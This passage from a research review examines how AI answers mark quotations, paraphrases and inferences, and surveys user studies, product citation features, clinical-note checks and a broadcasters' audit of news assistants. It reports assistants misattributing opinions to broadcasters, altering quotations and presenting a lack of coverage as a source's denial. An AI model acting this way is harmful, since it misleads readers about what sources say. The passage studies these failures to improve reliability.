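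How easily people can check a claim probably matters too. Kim's participants could open a page that often settled the question, whereas Ding's saw only an address. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes experiments on claims about data, in which citations opened a floating window with the steps and results of the analysis. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. For incorrect claims, they also worked better than showing the program code, probably because the window was easier to understand.

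These were accuracy ratings, so the type of measure can't be the whole explanation. When the evidence is relevant and easy to read, both people's ratings and their decisions can improve. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or broken sources might make a wrong answer more convincing, and Li and Aral's results with invalid references make that a serious concern.

### How often people open sources

Outside experiments, people open sources even less often. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and reported in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) that they clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to search pages with an AI summary. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*,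 found that the difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after they controlled for the wording of searches and for individual habits.

The 1% figure may be somewhat low. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Many searches also don't need checking. But these errors would have to be very large for the true rate of verification to be high.

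Researchers have more reason than most users to check citations, but they don't click on them much more often. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied more than 200,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Users of its question-answering tool opened a cited paper from 5.5% of the reports that another model judged good and 3.8% of those it judged poor. This is further evidence that clicks can reflect interest. Users could also read excerpts without leaving the report, and did so 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first, so experience may encourage checking.

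Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system, and their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Better design may not be enough to make people check references more often. In *Seeing to Think* (2026), changing how an interface displayed sources affected how people explored them, but people clicked through to the full text less than once per round in every design.

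| Study | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 16 people thinking aloud | Clicking on a source | 63.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Clicking on a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT | Clicking on a reference | About 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
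| Haddad and colleagues | Opening a cited paper | 3.8–5.5% of reports |
| Pew Research Center | Clicking on a cited source | 1% of visits |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, but they are highest where people had a set task and perhaps felt observed. They contrast with the survey mentioned earlier, in which 38% of people said they always verified a model's output. Self-reports probably overstate checking, although people can verify an answer without clicking its citations.

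### Preferences for answers with more citations

If people rarely open citations but still like to see them, developers who train models on user preferences may reward citations that don't support anything. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a website where people compared answers from two anonymous models that could search the web. They used about 12,000 votes to estimate how each feature of an answer affects its chance of winning.

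The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. On the scale the researchers used, an increase of one unit would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 55%. For about 800 conversations, another AI model judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

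These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may also be better researched. But the irrelevant citations matter for labeling because some accompanied inferences that went slightly beyond the source. A reader who sees only a citation number can't tell that the model made an inference.

Experts behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions and found that they preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons. Each standard deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the spread of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Since the analysis held the spread constant when measuring the effect of number, experts may dislike repeated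 citations of the same few papers. A much smaller dataset showed the same pattern.

Developers often replace human voters with AI judges. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges, none of which could open the sources. The judges favored a wider spread of sources more strongly than the experts did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. A model trained on the judges' choices could learn to cite many different papers whether or not those papers support its claims.

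### What this means for a "quoted" label

A "quoted" label could also make readers trust a sentence more without looking for the quotation, because it suggests that the system took care to separate its sources' words from its own. The effect might be stronger than that of a citation number, because "quoted" is a more specific claim. None of these experiments tested such a label, but people trusted invalid references as much as valid ones, so they might also trust a false "quoted" label as much as a true one.

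Low checking rates also weaken the case for labeling inferences. In the earlier ten-statement example with a loss of 5, if readers who don't check the inferences act on everything, labeling beats leaving the inferences out only when more than 29% of readers check them. Every rate in the table is below 29% except the one from the think-aloud sessions. The comparison is rough because those citations didn't mark any statement as riskier than the others, and an "inferred" label might lead readers to check more or to skip the statement.

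A string search can show that a "quoted" label is false. For paraphrases and inferences, developers can display the relevant passages next to the sentence so that readers don't have to open another page. Developers should judge labels by whether people rely less on false statements, since ratings of trust or satisfaction can rise even when the evidence is worthless. A direct test would label randomly chosen sentences "quoted" and record which false statements people accept.

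## Experiments on labels that mark doubt or missing support

The labels "inferred" and "model knowledge" should have the opposite effect from "quoted", because they warn readers that no source makes the statement. There appears to be no published experiment in which readers saw all four provenance labels. The interface that Sarkar and colleagues sketched is still hypothetical, and the existing tools they describe mark something narrower. For example, the text editor InkSync highlights passages where a model seems to have added new information and prompts the user to check them.

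Researchers have instead tested marks for missing support, low confidence and likely errors. These experiments are indirect evidence about provenance labels, since an inference can be more reliable than a quotation.

### Missing support in answers about research papers

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested marks for missing support with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. The system splits a chatbot's answers and the source papers into individual claims and matches them. It shows users which claims in an answer have a match in the papers, and red cards list relevant claims that the answer left out. The comparison interface linked sentences in the answer to passages in the papers, more like ordinary citations.

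Participants worked with four papers on Mars exploration. In one task they revised an AI-written comparison of the papers, and in the other they revised an AI-written defense of one paper against likely criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one task and the ordinary interface for the other.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
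| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail but kept about as much of its draft. The reliance score measures how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

Before counting, a program reduces words to their basic forms and drops common ones such as "the", but keeps "not". This leaves four words from "The ferry ran on 5 March": ferry, run, 5 and March. If an editor changes the sentence to "The ferry did not run on 5 March", the program counts one added word out of five, so reliance is 0.80 even though the edit reversed the meaning. Changing it to "On 5 March the boat was operating" barely alters the meaning but gives a reliance of 0.

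Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose this score to measure how much people edited, and they didn't assess the quality of the edited texts. Participants could therefore have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without lowering their score.

The marks also appeared on the chatbot's answers, not on the draft. Someone who doubted a sentence in the draft had to ask the chatbot about it, check the marks on the reply and then return to the draft. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people do when the sentence they are about to accept has a warning on it.

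Time pressure probably mattered too. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, although answers to prepared questions appeared immediately. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit. One wrote that it made them depend on the AI more and check less. Another made no edits and spent the time asking questions.

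The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study. Some had rushed through without using the tools, some had entered gibberish, and others reported that slow responses kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers chose whom to exclude without looking at the main outcomes, which limits the risk of bias. But the remaining participants were probably more engaged than typical users, who can also ignore a slow tool.

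The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest change in reliance. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its draft, with a correlation of 0.57, but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that detailed evidence may have weakened the link between people's general trust in the model and how much they edited its draft. If so, a trust rating would be an especially poor guide to how people use labeled answers.

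### Confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or dosing a blood pressure drug. The answer was either correct or incorrect, and it came with one of six indicators:

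- Nothing.
- A small label giving high or low confidence.
- The same label in a more prominent bubble.
- A confidence figure of 85% or 30%.
- Icons of sources.
- Icons of sources, with wording in the answer such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. That difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation. The type of indicator had an even smaller effect, and no two types produced significantly different ratings.

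In the same analysis, people's ratings averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. The confidence level therefore changed ratings about as much as correctness did. This is worrying because the researchers had paired high and low confidence with correct and incorrect answers alike, so a confident answer was no more likely to be right.

That design can show whether people respond to a label, but not whether an accurate label helps them. Each person also saw only one answer, so nobody could learn from experience whether the labels were reliable. Someone who uses labeled answers every day might learn that a particular system's "inferred" statements are usually right, or that its "quoted" label is often wrong.

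Participants then learned whether their answer was correct and rated their trust again. The type of indicator no longer had a significant effect, while correctness had a very large one. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable, because a confident error reduces trust more than a correct answer marked as doubtful does. The larger fall may be partly because people shown high confidence started with more trust.

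Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about what "confidence" meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

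Provenance labels could avoid some of this confusion, because readers can check a "quoted" label by searching the source. "Inferred" is easier to misread. Some readers might take it to mean "probably wrong", and others might think the model had reasoned especially carefully. Interviews like these would be a cheap way to find out how readers interpret the label before running a large experiment.

Participants in the experiment didn't have to act on an answer and couldn't open the sources in a screenshot. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people most often checked answers by searching online or reviewing the sources provided. Asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common methods. This suggests that a label pointing to a passage would fit people's habits better than a confidence score.

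### Showing the evidence or giving a verdict

An interface can show readers the relevant passage, or it can give them another AI's conclusion about whether the passage supports the answer. Irons and colleagues compared these approaches in the 162-person experiment described earlier, in which about 30% of the answers were false.

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) |
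|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 64.7% | 84% | 19% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 98% | 60% | 5.4 |

The columns for right and wrong answers are estimates calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates. By these estimates, people who read an AI's explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who read the retrieved paragraphs as evidence.

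Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, ranging from 80.8% with explanations to 85.7% with the full article. People who saw explanations accepted nearly all the right answers, which partly made up for the wrong answers they missed. At the same acceptance rates, explanations would lead to more correct judgments than paragraphs if more than about 74% of the answers were right.

But a wrong answer often does more harm than a right answer does good. Suppose, as in the ten-statement example, that acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 5. People who act on every answer they accept would gain about 0.30 per answer with paragraphs and lose about 0.21 with explanations. Ignoring reading time, paragraphs would be the better choice in this experiment whenever the loss from a wrong answer is more than about 0.8 times the gain from a right one.

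The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI verdicts. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted that AI, a fairly small model, to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a false answer anyway, but a model with neutral instructions would probably have caught more errors. Still, a developer could easily recreate this problem by asking a model to explain why its own inference follows from the sources.

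People accepted single-fact answers at fairly similar rates whatever support they saw. Explanations raised acceptance mainly for lists and summaries, which, like many inferences, require readers to combine information. A verdict may therefore do the most harm on the statements for which a labeling policy is most useful.

An accurate verdict can be very effective. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 81 people rate three short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts came with a panel that showed how many of their claims had been verified and named sources. The researchers made sure the panel was always right.

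| What came with the text | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Count of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without help, people couldn't tell true texts about history or chemistry from invented ones. With an accurate panel, they rated true texts about four points higher than false ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers didn't test every combination of topic and label. For example, the only false text with a panel was about matcha, while the unlabeled false texts were about silk and matcha.

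Zhang and colleagues also tested a working version of the program behind the panel on 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini. Its score separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.535, close to chance. The amount of supporting evidence alone scored 0.47, since many web pages can support a popular misconception. Checking whether the model answered the same question consistently did slightly better, at 0.60, but this can't detect an error the model repeats every time.

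If developers released the panel with a score this weak, people might rely on it as heavily as they did on the perfect version, but the experiment didn't test that. *eTracer* (2026) also used correct annotations instead of its own program's predictions to study highlights that mark supporting and contradicting sentences. Such designs isolate an interface's effect but give only an upper limit on how much a real system would help.

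Showing passages also has limits. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people's trust in answers based on retrieved documents didn't always match the answers' quality. Some people dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

### Highlighting doubtful text or removing it

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, came closest to comparing labels with suppression. They gave 148 people AI-written biographies containing some false details and asked them questions about the answers. A sentence about an architect shows the options:

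| Treatment | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| No treatment | "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" |
| Highlight doubtful text | The same sentence, with the doubtful part in orange |
| Highlight reliable text | The same sentence, with the reliable part in blue |
| Remove doubtful text | "He studied architecture [..]" |
| Make doubtful text vague | "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s" |

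People trusted answers more when doubtful details were removed or made vague than under the other treatments, and they didn't rate those answers as worse. This favors suppression if a developer's goal is trust. But some of the extra trust was deserved, since those answers contained fewer false statements. Highlighting an error leaves it in the answer, so a reader has good reason to trust the answer's author less.

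The comparison also depends on knowing which details are false. Do and Geyer used human judgments of factuality and corrected the vague sentences by hand. A system under a quote-only policy would not have this information, so readers would lose more true statements than they did here.

The vague version is an alternative to both policies. A model that can't support "Paris in 1950" may be able to support "another country in the 1950s", which is less specific but more likely to be true. However, a vague sentence can also hide that the model was unsure, so it still needs a provenance label.

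Highlighting doesn't always reduce trust. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 208 people. In the first, 104 IBM employees compared an answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of which was wrong, with a reliable source text. The researchers then colored the answer's words or phrases from red to green according to how well they matched the source, or added numerical scores. Trust in the AI rose even though the marks revealed many errors.

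Participants may have been rating the whole system, including its ability to flag its own mistakes. An assistant that wrote a false sentence and marked it in red could reasonably earn more trust than one that left it unmarked. Everyone also saw the plain version first, so the order might explain part of the change.

An earlier report on this work, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), separated people by their first impression of the answer. People who had first thought it inaccurate trusted the AI more after seeing the scores, while those who had thought it accurate trusted it less. The scores may have corrected both groups. The change could also be partly chance, since extreme first ratings tend to be followed by more average ones.

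Li and Aral got a less encouraging result with Google's search summaries. They highlighted statements in green if Google could match them to other pages and in orange if it could not. Both colors made people less willing to trust and share the information. Marking a statement as supported may remind readers that other statements might not be supported.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson measured whether people rejected wrong answers and accepted correct ones, which trust ratings can't show. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject correct ones. A reader who rejected every statement labeled "inferred" would also avoid some wrong statements and lose some correct ones.

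Doubt expressed in words can work better. In Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But*, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. If such a small change in wording matters this much, the labels "inferred" and "this is my conclusion from Sources A and B" could have quite different effects.

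Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2025) that programmers worked faster when highlights marked code they were likely to need to edit, but highlighting words the model had given a low probability brought no benefit. This is a reason to define labels by what the reader should do next, such as open a passage, check a step of reasoning or look for an outside source.

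*HoT* tried adding confidence levels to its highlights, because highlighted facts had made people accept more wrong answers. A second AI rated the highlights, giving low confidence to 13.8% of those in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. If both groups contained equally many highlights, 70% of the low-confidence ones would come from wrong answers, which makes a low rating informative. But the second AI also gave high confidence to 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers. Under the same assumption, 48% of the high-confidence highlights would come from wrong answers, so a high rating would barely help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

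### When unmarked statements seem truer

If a website puts warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume that it has checked the others and found them accurate. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named this the *implied truth effect* in their 2020 paper of that name.

In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings made marked headlines seem less accurate and unmarked ones seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. The table shows the results for false headlines.

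| Labels in use | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines and "true" marks on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Warnings reduced sharing of the headlines that had them by 13.7 percentage points and increased sharing of the false headlines that didn't by 6.4 points. With effects of this size, warnings reduce total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 32% of them. The real threshold could differ, because people might draw a stronger conclusion from a missing warning when warnings are common.

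The effect disappeared, and slightly reversed, when some true headlines were marked too, because an unmarked headline then looked unchecked instead of approved. This supports putting a provenance label on every sentence rather than only on inferences. If "inferred" were the only label, readers could mistake an unmarked claim from the model's memory for something in the sources. Do and colleagues found that people preferred colors on every phrase to colors on only the doubtful ones.

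Labeling everything doesn't fully solve the problem, because a wrong label can reassure readers more than a missing one. In the TROVE test described earlier, GPT-4o labeled more than half of the actual inferences as quotations or compressions. Readers would assume those sentences had been checked and approved, as they might with a false headline marked "true".

Evidence for the implied truth effect is mixed. Clayton, Blair and colleagues found no such effect in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020). Tags reading "Disputed" or "Rated false" lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but didn't change belief in unmarked headlines, whether true or false. A general warning about misleading stories did make people doubt true headlines. Both projects used separate news headlines. Sentences in a single answer may influence each other more because they come from the same author and often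 depend on one another.

### Labels for AI authorship and memory for sources

Labels such as "Made with AI" identify who or what wrote a text, whereas a provenance label identifies what a statement is based on. Every sentence in the ferry answer is AI-written, so an authorship label would be the same for the quotation from Source A and the guess about forty passengers.

Research on authorship labels mostly shows that people discount labeled content. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024), in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines even when they were true or a human had written them. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, people who saw "Made with AI" rated true texts 1.66 points above false ones. Both carried the same label, so people couldn't have used it to distinguish them. The label may have made people read more carefully, but the true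 texts with this label also covered different topics from the true text without it.

A label can help only while people remember it. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people develop ideas both alone and with a chatbot. A week later, participants were worse at remembering where an idea had come from if they had used AI, especially if they had done part of the work themselves. The experiment tested memory for authorship, not for labels, but a traveler could similarly remember that the ferry runs when the bridge is closed and that it ran on 5 March, and forget that only the first statement came from a document. If the traveler repeats both statements in an email, the next reader will see the label only if it is in the copied text.

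## What deployed AI products mark, and what audits of them find

A traveler can copy a label into an email only if the product wrote one, and current products mostly provide citations instead. These point to a source but don't show how the sentence relates to it.

### Citations without labels

Developers who build on Claude can turn on a feature that returns exact passages from the documents they supply. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the system splits plain text and PDF documents into sentences and returns the answer as a series of text blocks, some of which list supporting passages. The model writes each citation in a compact standard format, which software converts into the quoted passage and its location. Anthropic says the feature won't cite documents or locations that the developer didn't supply.

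This protects the wording of the passage but not of the claim next to it. In one of Anthropic's examples, "the grass is green" cites "The grass is green", and "water is essential" cites "Water is essential for life". The first claim copies its source and the second drops the qualification "for life", yet both have the same kind of citation.

An inference such as "The ferry ran on 5 March" might also come back with the sentences from Sources A and B attached, just as a paraphrase of both would. Without a citation, it would look like the remark about forty passengers, or like "According to the document", which needs no support. Anthropic also warns that requests for only JSON, a structured data format, may return few or no citations, and advises developers to check that every extracted value has one.

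Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents the user has chosen, with what Google calls "clear in-line citations". Readers can hover over a citation to see the quoted passage, and the citations stay clickable when the user saves an answer as a note, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*. If a source is very short, the citation refers to the whole document instead of a passage, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. NotebookLM also draws on the conversation so far, so an inference in one answer can be used in the next. Limiting the tool to chosen documents makes outside facts less likely, but a citation doesn't show whether the answer restates a passage or draws a conclusion from it.

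Both companies also present citations as a record of how the model produced its answer. Anthropic (2025) refers to the passages Claude "uses to generate responses", and an older help page from Google describes text that "was used by NotebookLM to build the response". Comparing the answer with the passage doesn't let a reader confirm that the model used the passage.

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, make it even harder for readers to tell reported facts from the agent's own analysis. Their reports mix the two, their citations often link to whole pages, and it can be unclear which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues assumed in their scoring that a citation also covers the uncited sentences before it. A reader who assumes the same will treat the agent's own analysis as sourced whenever a cited fact follows it.

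### Rules about expressing uncertainty

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). A model that is unsure about a significant part of its answer can "add a qualifier near the relevant part of the response" or put one at the end.

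Such a qualifier could appear in the same place as a provenance label, but it marks doubt rather than origin. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a string of characters that a standard program can compute from the word. OpenAI accepts an answer that gives only the correct hash, and also one that adds that the hash is widespread on the web and that the model recalls it. That addition is in effect an optional "model knowledge" label. OpenAI counts "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault, presumably because it casts doubt on a correct answer.

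Under these rules, a model with high confidence about the ferry could answer "yes" without marking the answer as an inference. If its confidence in Source B were low, it should add a qualifier even to an accurate paraphrase of that source.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't include how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it doesn't determine whether a model that is 80% sure should answer. In the ten-statement example, the choice depended on the loss from an error.

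A published rule also doesn't prove that models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, and describes bringing the company's systems closer to it as continuing work.

### Support grades for clinical notes

Companies that make software for drafting medical notes have to decide how to treat inferences, because doctors expect a note to contain conclusions. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes five grades for how well the transcript of a consultation supports a claim in the note. The last column shows the closest provenance labels.

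| Abridge's grade | Meaning | Closest provenance label |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript states it, with no meaningful difference | Quoted or paraphrased |
| Reasonable inference | Most clinicians would confidently infer it from the transcript | Inferred |
| Questionable inference | It is plausible, but so are other readings | Inferred |
| Unmentioned | The transcript neither states nor implies it | Model knowledge, if not made up |
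| Contradiction | The transcript conflicts with it | None |

A second scale rates the potential harm of an unsupported claim as minimal, moderate or major. The two scales roughly correspond to the probability and the loss in the ten-statement calculation.

Abridge's example of a reasonable inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation that covered continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, but never included the word "diabetes". The inference is likely but not certain, since doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

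Abridge calls the grades internal guidelines. One model checks the support for each claim in a draft and flags problems. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. For example, if a patient says they take Prozac and then corrects this to Lexapro, the system replaces Prozac with Lexapro in the note. Clinicians then review the draft with a tool that shows the evidence for each summary. Abridge therefore uses its grades mainly to correct or suppress claims before anyone reads them, rather than to label them for readers.

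Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on one of its own test sets, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. These figures are hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every claim would catch 100%. The set also includes claims that the company altered to make them unsupported, which may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes on its own.

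The definition of "unsupported" can matter as much as the quality of the detector. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Augnito, used an AI judge to check notes from 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. When told to accept only what the transcript explicitly stated, the judge classed an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. When it was told to also accept paraphrases, standard clinical phrases and conclusions that a trained clinician would draw, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human reviewers put the rate at 10.4%.

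If the strict judge flagged every claim the human reviewers rejected, about 70% of the claims it flagged were acceptable. Deleting every flagged claim would then remove more than two acceptable claims for each bad one. This is evidence against applying a strict quote-only rule to clinical notes.

However, inference doesn't explain the whole difference, because the second judge could also consult medical reference data, match brand names of drugs to generic ones and look for evidence in every section of the note. The judge and the humans had similar averages, but they may not have rejected the same claims, and the paper lists only one doctor as having checked the notes by hand.

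Both sets of instructions also allow only two verdicts, "supported" and "hallucinated". Under the second set, a headache the patient mentioned gets the same verdict as a likely ulcer inferred from burning pain and antacid use. Abridge's grades would distinguish the two, as would provenance labels.

### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of AI assistants, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public media organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each organization asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

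For each criterion, journalists chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant, for example, if it could materially mislead a reader. The table combines the counts that EBU published for each assistant.

| What the journalists judged | Answers | Significant issues | Any issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether sources support the claims | 2,709 | 31% | 56% |
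| Factual accuracy | 2,709 | 17% | 48% |
| Sufficient context | 2,709 | 14% | 45% |
| Accuracy of direct quotations | 1,053 | 12% | 40% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 2,709 | 6% | 24% |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 2,221 | 6% | 20% |

Altogether, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the others. Without Gemini, the overall rate of such sourcing issues would have been 18%.

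The journalists judged whether each answer distinguished opinion from fact and attributed opinions to the right person. Each of the four assistants had significant issues with this in 6–8% of its answers. The rate varied more among the organizations doing the judging, from 1% to 17%. Some of that variation may come from differences between languages, but the EBU also expects that journalists interpreted the criteria differently, despite shared training materials.

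This criterion only partly overlaps with a test for unmarked inference. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a view taken from an interview with a Czech politician. The label "paraphrased" would have been correct for that sentence, but the reader would still have mistaken an opinion for a fact. The conclusion that the ferry ran on 5 March is an inference but not an opinion. A labeling policy therefore needs to require the AI to name the speaker when the source reports someone's view.

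The last criterion in the table, which the EBU calls editorialization, is closer to unmarked inference. ChatGPT wrote that Donald Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" to set tariffs and attributed this to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither adjective. ChatGPT ended an answer based almost entirely on Radio France with an uncited summary that called Trump's figures exaggerated. Readers could easily attribute that judgment to Radio France. Labeling these sentences as the assistant's own conclusions would protect both broadcasters and readers. In a BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

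The audit doesn't show why ChatGPT wrote "simplistic". A journalist can see that the word isn't in the cited article, but not whether the model inferred it from the article's description of the tariffs or took it from other coverage. The journalists were also looking for faults, so their ratings don't show what ordinary readers would notice or believe.

Among answers with direct quotations, 40% had at least some problem with them, which suggests that quotation marks in an ordinary assistant's answer do not reliably indicate an accurate quotation. Copying the passage with software, as Anthropic's feature does, should prevent altered wording.

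These rates are for products from the first half of 2025, including versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o, and current assistants may do better. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) comes closer to a labeling policy than OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty does. It recommends that an assistant "clearly demarcate" what comes from sources and what is "in its own voice". In one of its examples of faulty reasoning, Perplexity was asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It found no information on the Georgian broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not. The attribution presented a lack of coverage as a denial by the broadcaster. The label "inferred from a lack of coverage on 1tv.ge" would have exposed the weak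 premise.

### Unsupported statements from research agents

In the 2026 test by Onweller and colleagues, between 23% and 61% of the research agents' cited claims lacked support, far more than in one of the benchmarks mentioned earlier.

Part of this disagreement may come from how each audit treats inference. In the Augnito study, changing the judge's instructions and reference material cut the measured error rate by almost three quarters for the same notes. A research agent's report probably draws many conclusions from several pages combined. A judge that checks each page separately could mark a sound conclusion as unsupported, while a more lenient judge could accept a weak one. An audit that counted reasonable inferences, questionable inferences and unmentioned claims separately would show how many of the unsupported statements would have been acceptable with a correct label.

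## Intelligence analysis, where judgments must be marked

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) already requires human authors at US intelligence agencies to distinguish evidence from inference. Its current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive sets nine "tradecraft standards" for analytic reports, and the first three cover sources, uncertainty, and the difference between information and judgment.

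### Information, assumptions and judgments

The third standard requires analysts to distinguish the information they started from, the assumptions they made and the judgments they reached. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change their minds.

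The ferry answer would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Information | The bridge was closed from 3 to 9 March (Source A). The ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed (Source B). |
| Assumptions | Both sources mean the same bridge and the same year, and nothing else stopped the ferry. |
| Judgment | The ferry very likely ran on 5 March. |
| What would change the judgment | A report of a storm or an engine failure that day |

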